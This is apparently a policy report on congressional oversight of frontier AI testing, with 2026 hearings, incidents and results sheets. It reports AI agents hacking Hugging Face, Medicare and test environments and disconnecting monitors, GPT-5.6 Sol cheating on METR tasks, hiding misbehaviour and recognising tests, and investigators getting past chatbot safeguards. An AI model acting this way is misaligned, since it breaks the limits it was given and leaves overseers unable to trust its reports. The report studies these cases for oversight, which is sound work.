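OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and mostly pointed to material that was already public. This included its presentation at a security conference, a blog post, technical reports from other companies, and an assessment by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. It did not release the logs. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, listed nine groups of unanswered questions, and set a new deadline of 15 September. The questions included how OpenAI had classified the models, the exact task and scoring it had given them, and reported cases of monitoring systems being disconnected in earlier tests.

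Anthropic, which had disclosed hacking incidents during its own tests, received a similar letter and also answered only in part, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). The company did not say how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container.

Casar was about to sponsor a bill to ban superintelligent AI, so he was not a neutral judge of these replies. He also gave OpenAI a fair reason to refuse when he asked it to publish its logs, because logs of a break-in can reveal passwords and unpatched flaws. A confidential request from a committee would have been harder to turn down. His list of open questions is still useful. OpenAI could probably have stated the models' risk classification in a sentence.

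Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The Democrats who signed the letter could not call such a hearing themselves. The Republican chair of a committee with jurisdiction could have called one, although The Next Web wrote in the headline of *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* that only Johnson could make it happen.

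Hawley was in a stronger position because he was a Republican and chaired his subcommittee. On 9 September he opened an investigation, sent OpenAI 16 questions, and requested documents on its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. He wanted the answers and documents by 1 October. According to Mother Jones, he asked why OpenAI had continued testing after it saw evidence of rogue behaviour. He also asked it to identify every incident since its founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system.

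An OpenAI spokesperson responded to criticism from senators that week by telling the Associated Press that the company had already "conducted an extensive investigation" of the incident and "published a detailed report," according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

### How much the outside reviewers could see

The dispute over OpenAI's reply was partly about whether the independent assessment could replace the company's own records. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). They mainly examined events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and part of the compromise continued after 13 July. Casar said the period open to them was 26 June to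 13 July, and complained that they had worked under supervision and had not seen all of the models' output.

Hawley wrote that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Outsiders can describe what the model did from the records they received, but they would need to run it to test whether it would act the same way under different conditions.

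The assessment also did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, and METR did not review the company's own investigation. Hawley nevertheless cited the assessment as evidence that OpenAI had known about the rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. He may be right, but to prove it he would need the company's internal messages and interviews with its staff. Congress is better placed than METR to get those because it can compel people to hand over documents and testify.

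### The hearing on 30 September

Hawley invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify at a subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on Wednesday 30 September. Altman declined. A spokesperson said the company had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, and a chair could remove that excuse by sending the invitation a month ahead. But private meetings are a poor substitute for testimony because the public cannot see what the company told members.

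The hearing also took place the day before OpenAI's documents were due, so the senators didn't have the company's answers to Hawley's 16 questions. They questioned five outside witnesses under oath, and nobody from OpenAI was in the room. If Hawley had waited three weeks, he could have questioned the witnesses about the documents, or about OpenAI's failure to send them.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, was the witness who knew most about the incident. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do. He warned that agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. According to Krishnan, he urged the government and the companies to tell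 the public more about three things:

- what frontier models can do
- how well their safeguards work
- incidents in which agents behave in unwanted ways

Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents had occurred, because companies may never report many of them. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called for independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

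METR had already proposed a more demanding arrangement for serious incidents, in which independent researchers would lead the investigation or review it in depth, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR would be an obvious candidate for this work, so it has an interest in the proposal. But the proposal addresses the complaints about the Hugging Face assessment, and Congress could use it as a checklist when asking how much access a reviewer had.

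Several senators supported more public reporting, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. There appears to be no public account of whether OpenAI met the 1 October deadline. A lawsuit filed the day before the hearing may have made the company's lawyers more cautious. An advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face incident, a claim the company calls "completely without merit". A company has no Fifth Amendment right to withhold documents that might incriminate it, but an executive can invoke the amendment to refuse to answer questions.

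Hawley will lose his chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. Hassan, the incoming chair of the full committee, could resend his questions under her own name. The new chair of the House Oversight Committee, on which Casar sits, could do the same with the nine groups of questions that Casar considers unanswered. In either case, OpenAI would be replying to a majority that can issue a subpoena.

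### A standing request for documents

A committee that holds regular hearings could send every developer the same document request each time, so that companies would know what records to keep. For a September hearing, the committee might write in late June and ask for the documents by early August, which would leave time for staff interviews and for a subpoena threat if a company stalled. The request could cover:

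- The system card and any risk report for each model released since the last hearing.
- A list of every test the developer used to decide whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds, including tests it abandoned or left out of the system card.
- Full reports from CAISI, the UK institute and other outside evaluators, with a reason for each redaction.
- The terms of each evaluator's access, including the number of days, the version of the model, what the developer withheld and any payment.
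- A count of the times a model acted outside its authorised limits during training, testing or internal use, and whom the developer told.

The list of tests is likely to cause the most resistance, because it would show what a developer chose not to publish. A committee could start by asking for only the name, date and purpose of each test, then request the full results for a few. That would protect most trade secrets and give staff a manageable amount to read.

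## Turning evaluation results into questions

If several developers answered that request twice a year, committee staff could have thousands of pages to read before each hearing. A member may have five minutes with a witness, which is enough for one or two results. Someone has to pick those results, work out how much they prove, and write questions that are hard to dodge.

### A results sheet

Staff could put each important result on a results sheet, a one-page summary with the same fields every time:

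| Field | What staff write in it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version the testers used, and whether customers can use it too |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could change or block the report |
| Access | What the developer let the tester see, and for how long |
| Safeguards | Whether the protections that customers face were on or off |
| Elicitation effort | The tools, time and computing power that testers used to bring out the model's full ability |
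| Number of runs | How many times the model tried each task |
| Result and uncertainty | The score, and the range of values that would also fit the data reasonably well |
| Human comparison | How long a person needs for the task, or how well people do without the model |
| Recognising the test | Any sign that the model knew it was in a test |
| Cheating | How often the model broke the test's rules, and how testers scored those attempts |
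| Developer's threshold | The danger threshold that the test bears on, and whether the developer thinks the model has crossed it |
| Decision | What the developer did next, such as releasing the model, delaying it or adding safeguards |

A witness can leave out almost any of these facts without saying anything untrue, and the sheet makes the gap easy to see. Using the same fields every time also helps staff notice changes. If a developer tested with the safeguards off in March and on in September, a lower score in September doesn't mean the model has become less capable.

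The last two fields, the threshold and the decision, are there to give members something to ask the company to justify. Akbik found that members mostly asked the Fed chair for facts and seldom for reasons.

Staff should leave a field blank when they don have the information, then try to get it by phone. They could also send the sheet to the tester and the developer a week before the hearing for factual corrections, much as GAO lets agencies comment on its draft reports. The developer would learn what members are likely to ask about, but witnesses usually give more useful answers on technical subjects when they have prepared. Staff from both parties should agree on each sheet, or members may spend the hearing arguing about whose numbers are right.

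### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating.

The measure, called the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how consistently the model finishes each one. Models usually complete the short tasks and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this pattern to find the time horizon.

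The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for the task, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A model with an 11-hour horizon would fail about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, and it might finish the others much faster. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run by itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made the measurement difficult. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR normally marks these attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if the attempts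 are left out, and to more than 270 hours if they are counted as successes.

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR's longest tasks take about a day, so an estimate far above that depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

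Anyone who quotes a single figure can therefore mislead people without misquoting METR. A lobbyist could cite 11.3 hours to argue that the model was only about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while a campaigner could cite 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work, to argue that it was far ahead of every rival. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Staff could fill in the sheet like this:

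| Field | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The final version, and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual restrictions |
| Tester | METR, under a confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve the published account |
| Access | Remote use of both versions, the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire |
| Safeguards | Blank: METR did not report which version produced the scores |
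| Elicitation effort | METR's own agent software; no figure for time or computing power |
| Number of runs | Blank |
| Result and uncertainty | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40), 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400), or over 270 hours |
| Human comparison | Part of the measure, which is in hours of human work |
| Recognising the test | Substantial signs, but no count |
| Cheating | The highest rate METR had detected in a public model with this software; no percentage |
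| Developer's threshold | Critical for AI self-improvement; METR believes the model is below it |
| Decision | Blank: staff would have to ask OpenAI |

The top of the range for the 71-hour estimate is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate is of little use. But a member needs to worry about a wide range mainly when its two ends would lead to different decisions. METR had earlier put the horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top was almost five times the bottom, but METR considered the model a low-risk improvement after taking the whole range into account.

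METR bases its belief that GPT-5.6 Sol is below the Critical threshold on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI shared, so the outside evaluator's reassurance depended partly on the developer's own figures. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't lead it to change any conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

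A member could ask OpenAI, "METR did not consider its own figures robust. What other evidence convinced you that this model was below your Critical threshold, and will you send it to us?" OpenAI must have had some basis for its decision, so it can either produce the evidence or refuse in public. METR could answer a narrower question: "On how many of the longest tasks did the model cheat, and how many did it finish without cheating?" Those counts would help members judge which of the three figures is most accurate.

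"Is it true that your model can work on its own for 270 hours?" is a bad question. It confuses human working time with the model's running time, and it uses the figure that credits the model for cheating. The witness can truthfully say no without telling the member anything useful.

### When a model recognises the test

METR also noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, can distort results. The model might hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better than it would with real users. It might also take risks it would otherwise avoid, because it treats the people and computers in the test as fake.

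Testers can look for awareness of being tested in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it, so developers can also examine its internal workings. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then behaved somewhat worse.

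A member may find METR's interpretation of the June results odd. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because a company that catches crude misconduct would probably catch more serious kinds. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

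Treating bad behaviour as good news and good behaviour as possible bad news is uncomfortable, and a developer could use this argument to excuse almost any result. METR says that settling the matter would require deep access to the company's internal systems. Outside testers don't get this access in an ordinary evaluation before release. If a developer tells a committee that unwanted behaviour has fallen by 90%, a member should ask how the company ruled out better concealment, and whether anyone outside it has checked.

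### Three runs out of ten, then six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later tested a newer version, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

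Ten runs per version are too few to show that the success rate doubled, even though successes rose from 3 to 6. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the exact interval is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, the model would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times. If it were above 65%, the chance of three or fewer successes would be just as small. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both intervals include 50%, so the two versions could have the same true success rate.

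Staff can compare the two versions directly with a Fisher exact test. If the versions were equally good, luck alone would split the nine successes among the twenty runs at least as unevenly as six to three, in either direction, about 37% of the time (p = 0.37). Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference significant. With 40 runs of each version and the same success rates (12 and 24 successes), luck would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

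The test doesn't show that the two versions are equally good. The newer one was probably better, since it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the earlier version never completed it. Counting the steps completed in each run would also help, because a run that stops at step 2 and one that stops at step 31 both count as failures. The earlier version averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

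Two other fields on the sheet matter more than the gap between the versions. Staff would write under elicitation effort that AISI let the earlier version process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. It was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget might do better. Under the result, they would add that the attack was easier because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

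The version field can matter too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, in which some people pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests. Anyone who uses AISI's results in that argument has to say which version of Mythos Preview they mean. AISI's account of the earlier version didn't report whether the safeguards were on or whether the model seemed to recognise the simulation, so staff would leave those fields blank.

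Congress can't compel AISI's staff to testify, so Anthropic would probably have to answer the questions. A member might ask, "Has anyone tested this model against a network with active defenders, and what happened?" AISI said it planned to build such tests, and members would learn more about real attacks from the answer than from another score on an undefended network. The member could then ask, "How many steps did each version complete on average, and did both have the same computing budget?" A witness who doesn't have the figures can send them later.

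A bad question would be, "Why did your model become twice as dangerous in a few weeks?" A well-briefed witness would correctly reply that the difference between three and six runs is not statistically significant. The member would have used her time on the weakest part of the evidence instead of the stronger finding that both versions had taken over a network without help.

### Four chatbots, one test each

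GAO's chatbot tests were even smaller, but they were large enough for some purposes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, covers the covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that Senator Hassan requested. GAO chose the four using survey and web-traffic data. It randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026).

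Every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform. GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one proposed date didn't match a scheduled event, and that other answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which platform produced which plan.

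Investigators need to get past a safeguard only once to show that it can fail, so one test of each platform was enough. But one test each can't show how often the safeguards fail or which platform has the best ones. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons among platforms. Each platform faced only one scenario, so any difference between two of them could come from the scenario, the investigator or luck. GAO also assessed only whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

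The human comparison is the weakest field on this sheet. According to CBS News, GAO wrote that AI had produced in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. But GAO did not have anyone attempt the same plans with only a search engine. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that GAO therefore had no measure of "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. Its experienced investigators estimated the "weeks or months" without measuring it, though they may well be right.

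It's also hard to tell how much the investigators themselves contributed. They assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate the three, and GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI re-ran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO did not verify this. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign accounts, and that it moderates them differently. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative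 AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

GAO's Kevin Walsh said one company's representatives went through more than 300 of GAO's prompts. About a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third responses that steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got the information they were after. A witness could present these results as a good record even though an attacker who gets a refusal can try again.

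Senator Hassan's planned hearing will probably start from this report. Three possible questions for the companies are:

- "Do the techniques GAO used still work on the model you sell today, and who outside your company has checked?"
- "Have you compared people planning an attack with your model and people using only a search engine, and what was the difference?"
- "Which of these four chatbots is the most dangerous?"

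The first question addresses the companies' best defence, that GAO tested old models. A company could answer it properly only if GAO shared its methods, so staff would need to arrange for GAO to do that confidentially before the hearing. The second is a request for the evidence that Anthropic said was missing, which the developers are well placed to collect. The third is a bad question because it can't be answered from the tests, and four witnesses would each use hearing time to explain why.

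The bad questions about all three tests assume that a result proves more than it does, so the witness can end the exchange with a truthful correction. Staff can catch most of these questions by writing down the shortest honest answer to each draft. If that answer is "no" or "the test didn't measure that", they should rewrite the question.

### Who could prepare the sheets

A committee would need only a few people to prepare the sheets, but those people would need the right training. If it wanted three sheets on each of four developers, and each sheet took three working days, one person could finish them in a little over seven weeks. If the documents arrived in early August for a September hearing, the committee would probably need two people.

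A committee's own staff are an obvious choice to interpret evaluation results because they know the members and will write the questions anyway. But they also work on bills and other hearings, and House committees have had far fewer staff since 1995, when a new Republican majority cut them by about a third. Committees may also struggle to hire people who can interpret evaluations, since those people can usually earn much more at an AI developer.

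The Congressional Research Service had about 600 staff in 2025, covering every subject Congress deals with. Its analysts are non-partisan, answer members' requests in confidence, and can often respond within days. They could check the statistics on a sheet or explain a method to a member, but they mostly work from published material and do not test models.

GAO is larger, with about 3,500 staff in 2025. Its science and technology team started in 2019 with 49 people and passed 100 within a few years, though it covers many subjects besides AI. The team already writes long assessments, including GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which came out in November. It also publishes short briefs that resemble a results sheet. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) explains how people misuse generative AI and ends with questions for policymakers. One is how AI benchmarks or auditing tools could promote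 security research. That question is reasonable for a general discussion, but a witness could talk about it for five minutes without committing to anything.

For the sheets, a committee would get more from another GAO service, targeted help on technical topics for congressional oversight. The arrangement could also help GAO, because staff working for a committee could use documents that the committee had obtained by subpoena. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how developers train and test generative AI, relied on published research, public documents and interviews, and reports that the companies GAO met did not disclose detailed information about their training data. But GAO's funding is not secure. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget almost in half, although Congress did not adopt the cut.

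Fellowship programmes place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, usually for about a year. One programme, TechCongress, has placed more than 100 people since 2016. Fellows are a quick and cheap source of expertise, but a fellow who learns to read evaluations for one hearing may leave before later ones. Outside donors pay for many fellows. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies helped fund a group of six AI fellows in Congress. A committee should check who pays a fellow before asking that fellow for a sheet on a particular developer.

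AI could do some of the reading for congressional staff. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI tools could let Congress and the courts search large government records and find the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions at much lower cost. Staff could likewise use a model to find every mention of an abandoned test in a developer's documents. But the most capable tools come from the companies under examination, so staff would have to keep confidential records away from a competitor's systems and check the model's findings against the originals.

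The most ambitious option is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, as Senator Van Hollen has proposed. Congress created it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, when it had about 140 full-time staff and cost about $22 million a year. Its board had six members from each chamber, split equally between the parties, which made it harder for either party to use the office against the other. Congress never repealed the law that set it up, so a revival would mainly require money. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

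Critics in 1995 said that the office duplicated other agencies' work and that its reports arrived too late to help with legislation. Both objections would apply to its work on AI. GAO's technology team now does much of the same work, and a study that took two years would describe models that few people still used. But the office would have permanent specialists who served both parties. Congress can hold a hearing before it settles this, because GAO already lends staff to committees, and two people from its technology team could prepare the sheets for March.

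## Running the session: witnesses, question time and closed meetings

Besides preparing questions, a committee has to choose witnesses who know the answers, divide up the time so that members can follow up, and decide how much of the session the public can watch. Between October and December 2026, legislators in New York, Sydney and Washington questioned technology executives in quite different ways, and a committee planning its first hearing on AI evaluations can learn from all of them.

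### Who should testify

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned representatives of four AI developers under oath about the dangers of their models. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Three former employees of AI companies also testified.

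Meta had agreed to take part in the New York City Council's AI oversight hearing, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI stayed away even after the council issued a subpoena. The company replied that it wanted to work with the city, which then turned to legal action, as CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports. A congressional committee could get the same range of responses, so the chair should check whether the committee has the votes for a subpoena before sending invitations.

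Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied "I don't know", according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). Dwyer added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best" and concluded that none of the four companies could put a number on the risk.

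Menin had reason to be annoyed, but her question was unlikely to get a useful answer from anyone, because there is no established method for turning evaluation results into a probability of catastrophe. Dwyer also said that developers should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. A council member could have followed up by asking whether OpenAI had written down that case for the model it was training at the time, and who outside the company had read it. The people who ran the tests and approved the training should know the answers, though a policy director might not.

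| Witness | Can best answer | Has an interest in saying |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Why the company released a model, and what result would have stopped it | That the company is responsible and its products are worth the risk |
| Head of testing | What a test measured, how hard the testers tried, and what they could not rule out | That the tests were thorough and the company acted on them |
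| Policy director | Which laws the company supports, and what it has promised governments | As little as possible that binds the company |
| Independent evaluator | What access the developer gave, and where the two disagree | That outside testing should expand, but nothing that would cost the evaluator access to the next model |
| CAISI official | What the government's tests found, and what the voluntary agreements allow | Whatever fits the administration's policy and protects the unit's budget |
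| Former employee | What managers knew, dropped or ignored before the employee left | That leaving was justified, and sometimes that Congress should pass a particular law |

For most results, a committee needs to hear from both the person at each developer who ran the tests and the person who decided what to do about the results. If only one comes, that witness can honestly refer the awkward questions to the other. The decision-maker isn't always the chief executive, so staff can ask the company in writing who approved a release, then invite that person by name.

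OpenAI's appearance before an Australian parliamentary inquiry, the day after the New York hearing, illustrates what a witness below the chief executive can do. In June, one of the company's AI agents got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurer. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, who had turned down a Senate invitation the week before, did not attend, so the company flew in its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

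Kwon apologised and said the delay arose because staff had wanted to understand the facts first and had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical contacts. He agreed that the agency might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. That had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

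Kwon was senior enough to admit a mistake and explain a decision, which questioners seldom asked the Fed chair to do. But OpenAI had already apologised in a blog post, so he had come to show contrition. A company that disputes the facts would probably send someone more guarded. The Straits Times also notes that Altman would have drawn more coverage. Publicity is one of the few penalties a committee can impose, so wanting a chief executive to testify is fair, but postponing a hearing on test results until one is free is not justified.

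Anthropic's witness in Sydney, head of safeguards Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. He was the right person to ask how Anthropic knew its search would have caught one.

Former employees can be the best witnesses, but they can also be the hardest to use if they mainly offer forecasts. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, told the New York council it was more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that misaligned AI could become a more powerful adversary than China. Both may be right, but members can't check a forecast during a hearing. If a former employee describes a test that managers cancelled, staff can request the records to check the account. Inside knowledge also goes out of date within months, so someone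 who left a year ago can say little about the latest model.

A CAISI official may have current results, but the administration normally reviews its officials' testimony before they give it. Members will learn more by asking what CAISI tested and what access it had than by asking whether the official thinks voluntary testing is enough.

### Five minutes at a time

In a House committee of 25 members, one round of five-minute questioning takes 125 minutes. If a member's time runs out halfway through an answer about a hacking test, the next member, from the other party, may ask about data centres instead. If a question takes one minute and the answer takes a minute and a half, each member can ask two questions. A member who spends a minute putting one question to four developers, and gets a one-minute answer from each, has used the whole turn.

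Committees usually give each member five minutes to question a whole panel, according to an archived guide, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*. The rules allow each member five minutes per witness, so 25 members questioning four witnesses could take 500 minutes, or more than eight hours.

The longer turns for selected members and for staff are separate allowances, so a committee can use up to an hour of each with a witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings*. An hour of staff questioning takes as long as 12 members' five-minute turns, but it could involve only two questioners, who can each stay on one test until the answer is clear. The staff who filled in a results sheet also know which fields are blank. Junior members may resent sitting through the extended questioning, so it should be short and leave time for everyone's five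 minutes.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some committees let the chair change the usual order of questions if the ranking member agrees, the chair announces the change beforehand, and it applies equally to both parties. Some also require questions to be relevant to the hearing's subject. A committee could adopt both rules in January.

The House's own reform committee ran the most thorough recent experiment. It worked from 2019 to 2022 and had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. From June 2021, its members sat around a table with the witnesses, with Democrats and Republicans in alternating seats. The chair began each hearing by allowing up to 30 minutes of extended questioning per witness, without strictly dividing the time between witnesses. Members could signal to the chair to follow up on someone else's question. Any member who still wanted five minutes of individual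 questioning could have it at the end.

The Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress used a flexible questioning format, which required no new House rule as long as nobody objected. Its *Final Report* (2022) describes the result as "more of a dialogue, and less posturing". Molly Reynolds, a Brookings Institution scholar who had testified under both this format and the usual one, said she felt much more effective under the flexible format, partly because members could immediately pursue a colleague's line of questioning.

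The committee was judging its own work and did not measure the difference. It also had an easier job than most committees because it could not write legislation, it studied how Congress runs, and no company's share price depended on its witnesses' testimony. Its chair, Derek Kilmer, acknowledged at one hearing that some House committees would find the format difficult and suggested subcommittees as a good place to experiment, according to a House transcript. The subcommittee that took over the committee's work has kept the roundtables and mixed seating, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization in the 118th Congress*, but it too has equal numbers from each party.

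A roundtable in April 2026 showed that the format does little by itself to focus a discussion. A House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives, academics and companies that use AI to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes members raising federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, military targeting, the war with Iran, energy use and how a district could attract AI firms. Representative Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, didn't think AI was going to kill everyone.

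Members were candid and seem to have listened to each other. But the subject was so broad that nobody had to explain a particular test. A roundtable on evaluation results should start from the results sheets, and the chair should bring members back to them.

A committee could also seat a developer and an evaluator on the same panel. If METR says that it could not test a model without its safeguards, a member can turn to the developer and ask why. If they sat on separate panels, an hour might pass before anyone asked the company, and its witness might already have left. However, the evaluator might not be willing to contradict the developer in person. Staff can reduce this risk by interviewing the evaluator alone beforehand, so that a member only has to ask for the same answer in public.

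### Twelve hours in private, then three in public

In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, how the company's advanced AI chips had reached China despite export controls. They also asked whether his relationship with an executive at one of Nvidia's customers had endangered national security. US officials say the executive had contact with a Chinese spy agency.

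On 1 December Huang answered questions under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. The only others present were his staff and lawyers, the chairs and ranking members of two House committees, and a lawyer from each committee, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Two days later he was the only witness at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee. The hearing lasted just over three hours by most accounts, and nearly four according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

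Huang was not forthcoming, even in private. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases members heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". But 12 hours of questioning by a few people did produce details. Huang said he had regularly deleted messages, including ones he exchanged with President Trump. He also said the White House had given him guidance on his testimony, and the committee received a copy of that memo.

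The House committees questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, separately the next day. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Teter contradicted Huang and told them about a conversation with the customer's executive that Huang had not mentioned. If the two had testified together, one might have just agreed with the other.

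Senators from both parties frequently cut Huang off, according to NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang's Three Hours Hearing*. He still admitted in public that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Teter had told him in 2025 that Nvidia would no longer sell to the customer. WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing* reports that, at the end, senators voted to subpoena the commerce secretary if he failed to attend a public hearing later that month. Voters could see that Republicans had joined in, although Trump had defended Huang.

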